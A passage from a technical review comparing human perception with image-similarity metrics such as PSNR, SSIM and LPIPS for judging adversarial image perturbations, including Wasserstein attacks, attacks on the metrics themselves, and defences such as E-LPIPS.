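The pairs also make this a test of naturalness rather than fidelity. The study used 600 different pairs from 200 altered images and their 200 originals, which suggests that most pairs showed two different scenes. The scores by subject also support this. For the colour attack with four regions, people chose altered pictures of mergansers, a kind of duck, 65% of the time and altered pictures of photocopiers 30% of the time. The small gradient attack produced the same pattern, so the workers' choices depended partly on the subject of the picture.

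This may explain why recolouring did so badly with Laidlaw and colleagues' participants, who called 75% of the pairs different at the large limit. A red umbrella that has turned green looks fine by itself, but anyone who saw the red one a second earlier will notice. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the two groups used different recolouring methods.

### Specks, outlines and colour fringes

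Vision depends more on contrast between neighbouring points than on absolute brightness. In the opinion piece *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) notes that people are poor at judging a pixel's exact intensity, just as they are poor at judging water temperature with a finger. Borji also argues that a small perturbation is easier to notice on a line sketch, which has no background texture to hide it. Vision scientists call this hiding effect masking.

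The panda results fit this account. People noticed a change to the central square at 6 steps but noticed a change to the whole photograph only at 9.5, even though the second change covers almost nine times as many values. Sen and colleagues suspect that people noticed the boundary of the square against the black and white fur. Changing the whole photograph creates no such boundary, which makes the change harder to see.

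**Specks in flat areas** are the opposite case, with a sharp boundary and nothing nearby to mask it. On a mid-grey image of 299×299 pixels, a budget of 0.005 can turn about 890 pixels black or white, changing each by about 128 steps. Sen and colleagues' participants noticed a change of 31 steps in 96 scattered pixels of the panda photograph. Measured by the 3-norm, the specks' distance from the original is almost nine times that threshold, and flat grey has less texture to mask them than the panda's fur does.

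A single speck can be hard to see. Many participants gave up on the directions that changed only one red value, even at 128 steps. But if a viewer enlarges a CIFAR-10 picture to 256×256 pixels by repeating each pixel, one speck becomes an 8×8 block. That is close in size to the 8×12 rectangle that people noticed at 35 steps in the cat photograph, so even one black or white speck would probably be visible.

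People noticed the altered pixels around the cat's eyes early, so position may matter as well. Sen and colleagues attribute the early detection to attention, but those pixels were also packed together while the others were scattered, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

**Edge outlines** from heavy smoothing should be harder to see. In the earlier example of an edge between brightness 0.8 and 0.2, smoothing changed the pixels on each side by about 8 steps, while the edge itself is a jump of 153. The jump masks the change, and the edge stays in the same place. However, Borji counts edges among the pixels that matter most to people. A viewer would be more likely to notice general softness than a line around each object, and mainly when comparing the image with the original.

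People probably notice colour fringes mostly through changes in brightness. In the panda photograph, they noticed red-only changes at a median of 57.5 steps and changes to all three channels at a median of 31, with 288 values altered in both cases. Red contributes about 30% of brightness, so the red-only change altered the brightness of 288 pixels by about 17 steps each. If all three channels moved the same way, as they would in black or white fur, the three-channel change altered the brightness of 96 pixels by 31 steps each. The 2-norms of these brightness changes are nearly equal, at 292 and 304. One pair of medians is weak evidence, but it agrees with the results of Aydin and colleagues, whose participants missed most displacements of colour when brightness stayed fixed.

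If this is right, fringes should be most visible when an attack moves green and least visible when it moves blue, at the same transport cost.

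## How image-similarity metrics score transported pixels

Researchers often use similarity metrics instead of asking viewers to judge images. These metrics respond to different features of an image, so they can rank the same two altered images in opposite orders, even when the original is a flat grey square.

### What the four common metrics respond to

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) depends only on the mean squared pixel difference, or MSE. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the formula is

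PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE)

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels. A higher score means a closer match, and halving every pixel difference adds 6 dB. *Tell-Tale Watermarks for Explanatory Reasoning in Synthetic Media Forensics* (2025) gives 30 to 50 dB as the typical range for satisfactory quality. This rule can fail when a change is concentrated in one place. An 8×12 checkerboard of black and white pixels on a mid-grey 299×299 image scores 35.7 dB, but a viewer would easily notice it unless they were far enough away for the squares to blend.

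SSIM (structural similarity) compares small windows. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, based it on the assumption that human vision is adapted to extract structure from a scene. In each window,

SSIM = [(2mn + C₁) / (m² + n² + C₁)] × [(2k + C₂) / (s² + t² + C₂)]

where m and n are the mean brightness of the original and the altered window, s² and t² are their variances, and k is their covariance. The constants, usually C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009, prevent division by a number close to zero. The reported score is normally the mean over all windows, and 1 means that the images are identical.

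FSIM (feature similarity) concentrates on edges and lines. At each pixel it compares the brightness gradient G, which is large at sharp edges, and the phase congruency P, which is high wherever fine and coarse wave patterns line up, whatever their contrast. With subscripts 1 and 2 for the two images, the local score is

S = [(2P₁P₂ + T₁) / (P₁² + P₂² + T₁)] × [(2G₁G₂ + T₂) / (G₁² + G₂² + T₂)]

where T₁ and T₂ are constants. FSIM is the average of S over the image, with each pixel weighted by the larger of P₁ and P₂. Areas where neither image has any features therefore count for almost nothing.

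LPIPS compares the activations of a neural network, called the backbone, when it receives each image:

LPIPS = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ |wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ − bₗₚ)|²

Here aₗₚ and bₗₚ are the lists of activations for the two images at position p in layer l, each scaled to length 1. Nₗ is the number of positions in the layer, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A lower score means a closer match. The weights wₗ come from the judgements of people who saw an original image with two distorted versions and picked the version closer to the original. The dataset of these judgements, BAPPS, contains about 484,000 of them, according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026).

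### Scoring the flat grey image

The 32×32 grey image with five black-and-white pairs uses almost all of a 0.005 budget and can be scored by hand. For comparison, suppose random noise makes each pixel of the same grey image 8/255 brighter or darker.

The pairs change ten pixels by 0.5 each, so the MSE is 10 × 0.25 / 1,024 = 0.00244 and the PSNR is 26.1 dB. The noise changes every pixel by 0.031, which gives an MSE of 0.00098 and a PSNR of 30.1 dB. By both metrics, the noisy image is closer to the original.

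For SSIM, the original has no variance, so s² and k are both zero. The means barely change, and the score of a window reduces to C₂ / (t² + C₂). With 7×7 windows, the calculation for the pairs is as follows:

1. The image has 26 × 26 = 676 window positions. If the pairs are far apart and away from the border, each one falls at least partly inside 56 windows, so 280 windows change and 396 keep a score of 1.
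2. In 210 of the changed windows, both pixels of a pair are inside. The variance is 2 × 0.25 / 49 = 0.0102, and the score is 0.0009 / 0.0111 = 0.08.
3. In the other 70, only one pixel is inside. The variance is 0.0050 and the score is 0.15.
4. The mean is (396 + 210 × 0.08 + 70 × 0.15) / 676, or about 0.63.

The noise gives every window a variance of about 0.00098, so each scores about 0.0009 / 0.00188, or 0.48. The image with the pairs is closer to the original by mean SSIM.

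The table also includes two changes that require about as much transport as the separate pairs. One is the faint drift of brightness to the right, and the other stacks the five pairs into a single block of 5×2 pixels.

| Change to the flat grey image | PSNR | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Faint drift to the right | 63.8 dB | above 0.999 |
| Five separate pairs | 26.1 dB | 0.63 |
| Five pairs in one block | 26.1 dB | 0.88 |
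| Noise of ±8/255 | 30.1 dB | 0.48 |

Both metrics correctly score the drift as negligible. Stacking the pairs does not change PSNR, but it raises mean SSIM from 0.63 to 0.88 because fewer windows contain a changed pixel. SSIM should probably fall instead, since a block is easier to find than scattered dots. In the experiment by Sen and colleagues, the closely packed changes around the cat's eyes were detected early, which also suggests that clustered changes are easier to find.

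SSIM's ranking of the pairs and the noise also depends on two arbitrary choices. The first is the value of C₂, a constant included for numerical stability rather than to model human vision. Making C₂ four times as large reverses the order, with the pairs scoring 0.71 and the noise 0.79. The second is taking the mean score over all windows. Ranking images by their worst window would also reverse the order, because that window scores 0.08 for the pairs and close to 0.48 for the noise.

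FSIM gives no weight to the untouched grey, which has no features. With the usual constant, the gradient part of its local score is 0.02 to 0.04 right beside a speck and averages about 0.65 in the noise, so this part agrees with PSNR. LPIPS can't be worked out by hand because it depends on the backbone and its learned weights.

How visible a change is depends on the size of the pixels on the screen, which PSNR and SSIM do not take into account. People are most sensitive to patterns with 2 to 4 cycles per degree of vision, according to Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*. They assume a typical viewing distance at which one degree covers 60 pixels. At that distance, a black pixel beside a white one forms a pattern of about 30 cycles per degree, which the eye largely blurs away. Random noise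 may be more visible because it also contains coarser patterns that survive the blur. If the viewer enlarges the picture eightfold, the black-and-white pairs drop to just under 4 cycles per degree, within the most sensitive range, and are probably far more visible than the noise.

### Human ratings of adversarial images

In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) compared metrics with people's ratings of real attacks. They cropped 12 ImageNet photographs to 299×299 pixels and ran six gradient attacks on each against the Inception V3 classifier. They ran each attack at five strengths, with distortion ranging from invisible to severe, to make 360 altered images.

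Eighteen people rated the images in a laboratory with controlled lighting. They knew that the original was always on the left and the altered image on the right. They rated the damage from 1, "very annoying", to 5, "imperceptible", in three sessions of up to 20 minutes. Fezza and colleagues averaged the ratings for each image and compared the averages with 15 metrics and three pixel norms.

The table shows some of the results. Rank correlation measures whether a metric puts the images in the same order as people. Linear correlation measures how closely the scores match people's ratings once the researchers have fitted a curve to convert one into the other. MAD (most apparent distortion) is an older metric that models visibility, and ℓ0 is the number of changed pixels.

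| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| ℓ2 | 0.958 | 0.914 |
| FSIM | 0.943 | 0.891 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 |
| ℓ0 | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.645 | 0.517 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that quality metrics should replace pixel norms. Their results support this for ℓ∞ but not for ℓ2, which ranked the images better than 13 of the 15 metrics and tied with PSNR. The tie is inevitable because, for images of equal size, PSNR is ℓ2 on another scale. Their difference in linear correlation must come from the curve fitting.

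Squared error probably did so well because all six attacks spread noise-like changes over the picture, and the images differed mainly in how strong the noise was. Almost any measure of the total change would rank such images well. The same metrics do much worse when the types of change differ more. On TID2013, a set of photographs with 24 kinds of distortion, Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, report rank correlations of 0.687 for PSNR, 0.627 for SSIM and 0.851 for FSIM.

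They also report that in another dataset, KADID-10k, people rated a brightened photograph 4.4 out of 5 and a blurred copy of the same photograph 1.2, although the two had the same PSNR. Across four datasets, they found 24,623 pairs of distorted images whose PSNR differed by less than 0.25 dB. PSNR identified the image people preferred in 48.7% of these pairs, no better than chance, while LPIPS with the VGG backbone did so in 65.3%.

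A Wasserstein attack leaves a few strong specks or edge lines, while an ℓ∞ attack spreads noise over the whole picture. Because of this difference, comparing the two attacks resembles TID2013 more than the study by Fezza and colleagues, and that study's correlations above 0.9 are a poor guide to the comparison. The study also included no Wasserstein attack and did not test LPIPS, whose average score closely tracked people's detection rates in the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues.

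### Flat areas and texture

SSIM includes a form of masking, the hiding of small changes by texture. If a window has texture with variance s² and the attack adds unrelated noise with variance v, the structure part of the formula becomes

(2s² + C₂) / (2s² + v + C₂)

The same ±8/255 noise scores 0.48 on flat grey and 0.96 on texture with a standard deviation of 0.1 (about 25 brightness steps).

Two watermarking papers show how much the placement of a change matters. A watermark, like an adversarial perturbation, is a deliberate change that viewers should not notice. *CASIAL* (2026) compares two versions of one method, one of which moves the change out of smooth backgrounds into areas where it is harder to see. PSNR is almost the same, at 40.79 and 40.82 dB, but the better placement raises SSIM from 0.967 to 0.978 and cuts LPIPS from 0.020 to 0.007. In *Mask Image Watermarking* (2025), images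 with favourable scores often had visible artefacts. A model of just-noticeable differences, which limits the change in each pixel according to its surroundings, was more effective against these artefacts than training with an LPIPS penalty.

The thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports a similar result for changes that make images easier to find in a search index. A perturbation of at most 4 steps out of 255 was visible in flat areas such as sea and sky. When a handcrafted visibility model controlled the changes, the largest change averaged 14.5 steps but was very hard to notice. The thesis also reports that, for such small changes, LPIPS captured masking and the effect of background brightness less well than handcrafted models, but it gives no figures.

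The handcrafted model calculates a visibility limit for each pixel by adding an allowance for background brightness to one for local contrast, then subtracting 0.3 times the smaller. In the grey example, the background is flat mid-grey, so the contrast allowance is zero and the limit is the brightness allowance of 3 steps. The noise is about 2.7 times this limit, and the specks are about 42 times. The model would therefore rate both as visible and the specks as far worse, but it checks each pixel separately and so doesn't account for how many have changed.

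Hammou and colleagues tested 34 metrics on masking with artificial patterns. For each metric, they added a small striped patch to a background, recorded how the score changed as the patch became stronger, and compared the scores with the contrast at which people detect the patch. Their usual background has the luminance that a pixel value of 0.5 produces on an ordinary screen, so the plain version of the test closely matches the flat grey example. In the table, a value of 1 would mean perfect agreement with human detection.

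| Metric | Patch on plain grey | Patch on stripes | Patch on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| SSIM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| SSIM at several scales | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| FSIM, colour version | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| LPIPS, VGG | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| LPIPS, shift-tolerant | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

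LPIPS is among the best metrics at masking but does poorly on plain backgrounds. This may explain the apparent conflict between its masking result and the thesis, which describes changes that were visible in sea and sky. The plain-grey column is the relevant one for isolated specks in a flat area, and neither SSIM nor LPIPS does well there. ColorVideoVDP does best, but it has an advantage because its design includes the same model of human sensitivity that the researchers used as the standard.

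SSIM scored 0.06 on plain grey because it responds too strongly to fine detail. It also showed little masking in these tests, although its formula includes a texture term. The constant C₂ may be the reason, since it is larger than that term until the texture's standard deviation exceeds about five brightness steps.

### Recent disagreements between SSIM and LPIPS

Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attacked detectors of AI-generated pictures. These detectors pass a picture through an image generator's compression network and measure how closely the reconstruction matches the original, because generated pictures are usually reconstructed more accurately than photographs. One attack disturbs the compressed version, and the other directly increases the difference between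 the picture and its reconstruction.

With both attacks limited to 3 steps out of 255, SSIM was about 0.96 for each, while LPIPS was about 0.24 for the attack on the compressed version and 0.38 for the other. Judged by SSIM alone, the two attacks would seem equally mild. Demchenko and colleagues accept the LPIPS ranking and describe the second attack as more apparent, but they did not check this with a panel of viewers. The second attack also works by increasing an LPIPS distance, though not the distance to the original picture, so its high score may partly reflect the attack's effect on the LPIPS network.

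LPIPS can also be too lenient. In the same comparison, JPEG-compressed pictures had significant artefacts but lower LPIPS values than the attacked ones. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) shows faces with similar LPIPS values but clearly different amounts of visible distortion. The StegaStamp watermark left artefacts, while the HiDDeN watermark only blurred the picture. The paper advises against using LPIPS alone, although its evidence is a few selected images.

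In *WARP* (2026), a benchmark for watermarks, an older watermarking method got one of the worst LPIPS scores, but its SSIM score indicated fairly minor damage. The paper suggests that LPIPS detected fine texture damage that SSIM averaged away. The same could happen with the sparse changes of an exact Wasserstein attack, since most SSIM windows in a large photograph would contain no changed pixels.

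### Displaced images

Unlike PSNR and SSIM, Wasserstein distance was meant to treat small displacements as small changes. In the earlier 32×32 picture of a square with brightness 0.8 on a background of 0.5, shifting the square by one pixel changes 32 pixels by 0.3. The resulting PSNR is 25.5 dB, slightly worse than for the five black-and-white pairs on flat grey, but the mean SSIM is about 0.83, clearly better than the pairs' 0.63. The shifted picture has no artefacts, and nobody could tell that the square had moved without seeing the original.

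In *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) measured how much metrics and people differ in their sensitivity to image shifts. Five observers made 1,500 forced choices between distorted photographs and their originals, which the researchers used to find the level of distortion that people detect 75% of the time. They converted each metric to the same scale and found the shift at which it reached this level. They also measured directly how large a shift must be for people to notice it.

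People noticed a shift of natural photographs at about 0.23 degrees of visual angle. On ImageNet photographs, SSIM reached the visibility threshold at 0.033 degrees, root-mean-square error at 0.036 and LPIPS at 0.05, all shifts several times too small for people to notice. Two other network-based metrics, DISTS and PIM, came closer, with thresholds of 0.13 and 0.15 degrees, but the uncertainty was about as large as the thresholds.

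*Elastic3D* (2025) reports that PSNR and SSIM fall quickly when an image moves by a few pixels, even though its texture is intact. Its replacement for PSNR searches nearby for the best-matching patch and still gives fairly good scores for shifts of up to about 13 pixels. In *HAPS* (2026), a study of microscope images of tissue, SSIM dropped at the slightest shift, rotation or stretching, and the LPIPS and DISTS distances rose sharply.

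Metrics that tolerate shifts may miss other changes. Ghildyal and Liu's shift-tolerant LPIPS scores 0.50 and 0.41 on the masking tests in Hammou and colleagues' table, about half as much as the ordinary AlexNet version. A metric that tolerates shifts by averaging neighbouring pixels would also partly cancel out a black dot beside a white one. This matters for Wasserstein attacks because, at small budgets, they can make such dots but cannot shift a whole photograph.

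### Colour fringes

PSNR gives equal weight to red, green and blue. On a flat grey colour image of 32×32 pixels, a budget of 0.005 allows either five black-and-white pixel pairs or 15 pairs in which only one colour moves, and all score 26.1 dB. If the images are first converted to greyscale, the 15 pairs score about 26 dB when green moves, 32 dB when red moves and 40 dB when blue moves. The greyscale scores reflect the change in brightness but not in hue.

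The visibility model in the watermarking thesis also sets a different limit on changes to each colour. The limit is inversely proportional to the colour's share of brightness, so blue may change about five times as much as green.

Two papers differ on how LPIPS treats colour. *MT-Mark* (2025) argues that PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS miss subtle colour shifts, so it adds ColorVideoVDP. Hammou and colleagues found that LPIPS generally exaggerates colour differences relative to brightness differences. They used strong contrasts, far above the point where people start to notice a pattern, so LPIPS may underrate faint colour changes and overrate strong ones. ColorVideoVDP balanced colour and brightness best and is probably the better choice for colour fringes, though nobody seems to have tested it on them.

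### Scores without an original

All the metrics so far are full-reference, meaning they need the original image and can therefore estimate fidelity. No-reference metrics, such as NIQE and BRISQUE, use only the image being scored. These two estimate naturalness by measuring how far the image's statistics deviate from those of natural images, but they don't measure whether it still shows the same scene.

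Full-reference and no-reference metrics can disagree for good reasons. For example, a recoloured photograph can look natural but differ greatly from the original. *WARP* recommends reporting both kinds, and notes that full-reference metrics overstate the damage from geometric changes. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures of image quality because individual metrics can disagree on adversarial images and attackers can target individual metrics.

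*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 full-reference metrics predict naturalness. Participants rated single images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The altered images came from six attacks that change colours or redraw the picture with an image generator. For each attack, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the average ratings and each metric.

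Fazlija and colleagues conclude that no current metric matches human perception well enough. The highest correlation was 0.459, for the metric TOPIQ on one colour attack, but TOPIQ's correlation on another colour attack was −0.057. For one generator-based attack, the best of the 15 metrics reached only 0.097.

That conclusion is too broad for this test. The metrics measured distance to an original that the participants never saw, so a low correlation is to be expected if fidelity and naturalness differ. Random variation in the ratings also lowers the correlations, because the study spread about 34,000 ratings over some 10,000 images. And each correlation covers one attack, without the wide range of strengths that made ranking easy in the study by Fezza and colleagues.

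### Newer metrics

The JLD metric of Saini and colleagues is one of the most accurate full-reference metrics on ordinary distortions. It takes features from an early layer of a vision network, which still contain local detail, and keeps the 64 of 384 directions that most affect the network's final output. It then measures how much the two images differ in those directions and adds a term for the difference between the network's outputs for the two images. Fitting it takes 100 unlabelled images and no human ratings.

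JLD's rank correlation with people's ratings averages 0.926 over four datasets, compared with 0.900 for FSIM, 0.802 for LPIPS with VGG, 0.760 for PSNR and 0.749 for SSIM. JLD is also less sensitive to changes in image size. When the researchers doubled the resolution of the TID2013 images, the correlation fell from 0.757 to 0.661 for LPIPS, but only from 0.850 to 0.845 for JLD's main term. This would help with CIFAR-10 images, which people usually have to enlarge to inspect.

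In a small study, ten people judged cases where the metrics disagreed. They agreed with JLD in 24 of 28 decided trials and with DISTS in 14 of 26. The published tests use distortions such as blur, noise and compression, not adversarial images. JLD is also designed to ignore most small changes, so at least 89% of the possible directions of pixel change have no first-order effect on its main term. This may suit ordinary photographs, but it lets an attacker alter an image in many directions without affecting the score.

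## When the attack also changes the metric's answer

LPIPS compares images using activations from an image classifier, and adversarial attacks disturb these activations. An attack on a classifier may therefore raise the LPIPS distance by more than the visible change warrants, even if the attack doesn't target LPIPS. The risk should be greatest when LPIPS uses the attacked network, or a closely related one, as its backbone.

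### Why the backbone matters

A filter in the first layer of a typical network multiplies the 27 values in a 3×3 patch of colour pixels by 27 weights and adds the results. Suppose every weight is 1 or −1. If an attack changes each value by 0.01 and gives each change the same sign as its weight, the filter's activation changes by 0.27. If the signs of the changes are random, they mostly cancel and the activation changes by about 0.05. LPIPS squares differences in activation, so before rescaling, the matched change counts about 27 times as much as the random one, although both change every value by the same amount.

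The matched change would affect a backbone with unrelated weights no more than a random change would. Real networks probably fall in between, because those trained on similar photographs learn partly similar filters.

Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, measured how much LPIPS responds to very small changes of equal ℓ2 size in different directions on ten photographs. A change in the most sensitive direction raised LPIPS about 4,540 times as much as one in the average direction. On smaller images, a change in the least sensitive direction raised it less than a hundred-thousandth as much as one in the average direction.

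### The TransferLab experiment

Bezirganyan (2023), in *Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?*, tested whether attacks on a classifier also affect LPIPS. Bezirganyan used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and ran three attacks against a VGG classifier: projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ limit, the Frank-Wolfe attack by Wu and colleagues, and the smoothed Wasserstein attack by Hu and colleagues.

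Bezirganyan also made ten controls for each original, each by adding the perturbation from a randomly chosen attacked image and clipping the result to the valid range. The controls were meant to look like attacked images without fooling the classifier. If LPIPS gave the two groups different scores, the adversarial direction of the change would be the likely cause.

Under the ℓ∞ attack, with a limit of 0.05 (about 13 brightness steps), the classifier mislabelled 99% of attacked images and 7.2% of controls. The comparison kept only the attacked images that fooled the classifier and the controls that did not. Bezirganyan chose budgets for the Wasserstein attacks so that they fooled VGG about as often.

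The table gives the gap between the LPIPS scores of attacked images and controls, measured as the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores. This distance is the average amount by which the scores in one set must move to match the other.

| Attack | Limit | VGG backbone | AlexNet | SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.05 | 0.181 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 0.0335 | not given | 0.157 | 0.181 |
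| Hu and colleagues | 0.321 | not given | 0.513 | 0.259 |

The plot with the gap of 0.007 has the label AlexNet, but the surrounding text suggests that it shows SqueezeNet.

Bezirganyan concludes that the Wasserstein attacks transfer to LPIPS with a different backbone but the ℓ∞ attack doesn't. On this view, researchers can't use LPIPS to compare the two kinds of attack, so they still need to survey people.

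The write-up names VGG-11 as the target network when it describes the attacks, but later gives VGG-16 as the target in every experiment. If the target was VGG-16, the 0.181 gap is for a metric and a classifier with the same architecture. If it was VGG-11, the attack had transferred to a related network.

### Did the metric or the control cause the gap?

The ℓ∞ result is good evidence that the backbone matters, because attacked images and controls had almost the same amount of noise and the gap nearly disappeared when only the backbone changed. The Wasserstein result is much weaker evidence, because the controls may not have looked like the attacked images. Bezirganyan acknowledges in a footnote that a perturbation from another image might be easier to see.

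Adding a transported perturbation to another image can break the constraints under which it was made. Suppose an attack turns two grey pixels (0.5, 0.5) into (0, 1), a perturbation of (−0.5, +0.5). Adding this to (0.2, 0.6) gives (−0.3, 1.1), which becomes (0, 1) after clipping. The total mass has risen from 0.8 to 1, and the pixels have changed by 0.2 and 0.4 instead of 0.5 each.

Clipping affects large changes far more than small ones. If an attack raises a pixel by 0.5 and the same change is applied to another image, where the matching pixel is equally likely to have any brightness from 0 to 1, the average increase after clipping is 0.375, a quarter less. An increase of 0.05 shrinks by only 2.5% on average. Clipping therefore barely alters the ℓ∞ controls, but it can make controls for strong Wasserstein specks much milder than the attacked images.

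How visible a change is also depends on its position. A faint outline may be hard to see along the edge that produced it but obvious across the sky in another picture. Moving noise of equal strength everywhere to another picture affects its visibility less, although it too is easier to see in flat areas.

These two effects work in opposite directions, and the results for the attack by Hu and colleagues fit both. At the large budget, the attacked images' LPIPS scores had two peaks, one near zero and one above the controls. At a budget of 0.0005, the scores had a single peak, below the controls. The gap with SqueezeNet was still 0.194, because it is calculated without regard to which group scores higher. If the attack only inflated LPIPS, the attacked images should have scored higher than the controls at both budgets.

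The peak near zero is another sign that the controls differed. If the perturbations behind that peak had been tiny, controls that reused them would also have scored near zero. Bezirganyan describes only one peak for the controls, so some perturbations may have been hard to notice in their own image but not in others. A small group of low-scoring controls could also have gone unnoticed in the plots.

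Dropping every control that the classifier mislabelled may have widened the gap, because it probably removes some of the most heavily altered controls. This hardly matters for the ℓ∞ attack, where only 7.2% of controls were mislabelled, but the write-up doesn't include that rate for the Wasserstein attacks.

The LPIPS scores of the attacked images may also have been accurate. On flat grey, a budget of 0.0335 is enough to turn 6.7% of the pixels black or white. The budget of 0.321 is enough for about 21%, if it adds up the distances for three equally bright channels, as Hu and colleagues do. In the published examples from their attack, LPIPS scores are below 0.2 for images with barely visible changes and 0.2 or more for those with obvious changes.

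The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether LPIPS is fit for comparing Wasserstein and pixel-norm attacks, because nobody measured how visible the changes were in the attacked images and controls. The conclusion that Wasserstein attacks transfer better to unknown classifiers has the same problem. A higher LPIPS score from AlexNet's activations doesn't mean that AlexNet would mislabel the image, and the write-up gives no error rates for AlexNet or SqueezeNet.

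### A control that would separate the explanations

A better control would change the same image in nearly the same way. For example, a researcher could reverse every move in the attack's transport plan, so that mass sent one pixel to the right goes one pixel to the left instead. The image's total mass and the plan's transport cost would stay the same, and each dark mark would stay in place with its bright mark on the other side. Moves that would send mass outside the frame or push a pixel above white could keep their original direction.

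Some reversed images might still fool the classifier, since they darken the same pixels. The researcher should report scores for these images separately rather than discard them. People would then compare the attacked and reversed images with the original, without knowing which was which.

| Human detection | LPIPS | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Higher for attacked images | The attack inflated the metric |
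| Higher for attacked images | Higher for attacked images | The metric may be right |
| Equal | Equal | The old controls caused the gap |

LPIPS could exaggerate the difference even if people do notice the attacked images more often. To check this, the researcher could add ordinary specks of several strengths to the same photographs and find the strength at which people notice the specks as often as the attack. If the attacked images have higher LPIPS scores than the equally noticeable specked images, the attack has inflated the score. Repeating the test with several backbones would show whether this excess shrinks as the backbone becomes less like the attacked classifier.

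### Direct attacks on similarity metrics

An attacker can also target the metric itself. Kettunen and colleagues attacked LPIPS in both directions on 30 photographs. One attack limited the ℓ2 change and raised LPIPS as far as possible. With the VGG backbone, LPIPS between the original and its nearly identical copy reached 3.12 times the average distance between different photographs in the dataset.

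The other attack kept the image's LPIPS distance from the original equal to that of a slightly noisy copy while pulling the image towards a completely different photograph. With the VGG backbone, the result was about 16 times as far from the original in ℓ2 as the noisy copy, and some of the images looked very different from their originals. A low LPIPS score therefore doesn't guarantee that an image resembles the original if someone has optimised the image against LPIPS.

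Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested more metrics. They used sets of an original image and two distorted versions, and kept the 12,227 sets in which all five human judges had picked the same version as closer to the original. They then altered the preferred version slightly until the metric scored the other one as closer.

They also tested whether attacks transfer between metrics. They warped images to fool LPIPS with AlexNet and removed any with visible changes, which left 2,726. They then scored these with other metrics, both before and after a further 20 gradient steps against the AlexNet version. The table gives the percentage of correct rankings that each attack reversed. A dash means the comparison doesn't apply or they did not include it.

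| Metric | Gradient attack | One pixel | Transferred warp | Transferred warp and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 24 | 43 | 4 | 12 |
| SSIM | 54 | 18 | 4 | 26 |
| DISTS | 21 | 67 | 6 | 33 |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 78 | 82 | – | – |
| LPIPS, VGG | 88 | 66 | 6 | 43 |
| LPIPS, shift-tolerant AlexNet | – | – | 4 | 13 |
| E-LPIPS | – | – | 21 | 33 |
| PIM-1 | – | – | 31 | 39 |

The gradient attack changed each value by at most about four brightness steps. The one-pixel attack needs only the metric's score, and of these attacks it most resembles an isolated speck in a Wasserstein adversarial image. It reversed 82% of rankings for LPIPS with AlexNet but only 18% for SSIM. Ghildyal and Liu consider one changed pixel imperceptible. This is doubtful when a 64×64 image is enlarged, but one speck would hardly reverse a unanimous human preference.

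Changing the backbone gives only partial protection. Warps made against AlexNet reversed 6% of rankings for the VGG version, but adding the gradient steps raised this to 43%. Random warps of the same size might also reverse some rankings, so the adversarial direction may not account for all of these reversals.

Metrics that score an image without its original have the same weakness. In *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (2024), Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues ran nine attacks designed to raise the scores of 15 such metrics, and all 15 were vulnerable. With scores rescaled so that unaltered images ranged from 0 to 1, the average gain was 0.10 for the most resistant metric, MANIQA, and 2.59 for the least resistant, FPR, so an attacked image could score far above every unaltered one. The study did not test LPIPS. It used PSNR and SSIM to measure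 the damage to the images, on the grounds that simple formulas are harder to manipulate.

### E-LPIPS and other defences

Kettunen and colleagues designed E-LPIPS to resist such attacks by averaging LPIPS over many random versions of the two images:

E-LPIPS(x, y) = E[LPIPS(T(x), T(y))]

Here T is a random transformation that applies equally to both images, and E is the average over all such transformations. Each T combines several steps:

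1. Shrink the images by a whole-number factor from 1 to 8, with smaller factors more likely.
2. Shift them by up to seven pixels in each direction.
3. Flip them, or swap rows and columns, at random.
4. Shuffle the colour channels and dim each by a random amount.

A change that matches the network's filters in one version will usually match them less well in the others. E-LPIPS also compares the raw pixels and the activations from every convolutional layer. It randomly switches off 1% of the activations and uses an average in place of max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small area. For a precise score, Kettunen and colleagues recommend at least 300 random versions.

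Each addition made the metric more resistant to attack. In the attack that pulled the image towards another photograph, the extra layers and average pooling reduced the ℓ2 distance from about 16 times that of the noisy copy to 14.5 times. Shifts and flips reduced it to 10.8, colour changes to 6.3, shrinking to 4.6 and dropout to 3.0. Agreement with human choices barely changed, at 69.2% compared with 68.7% for ordinary LPIPS with VGG.

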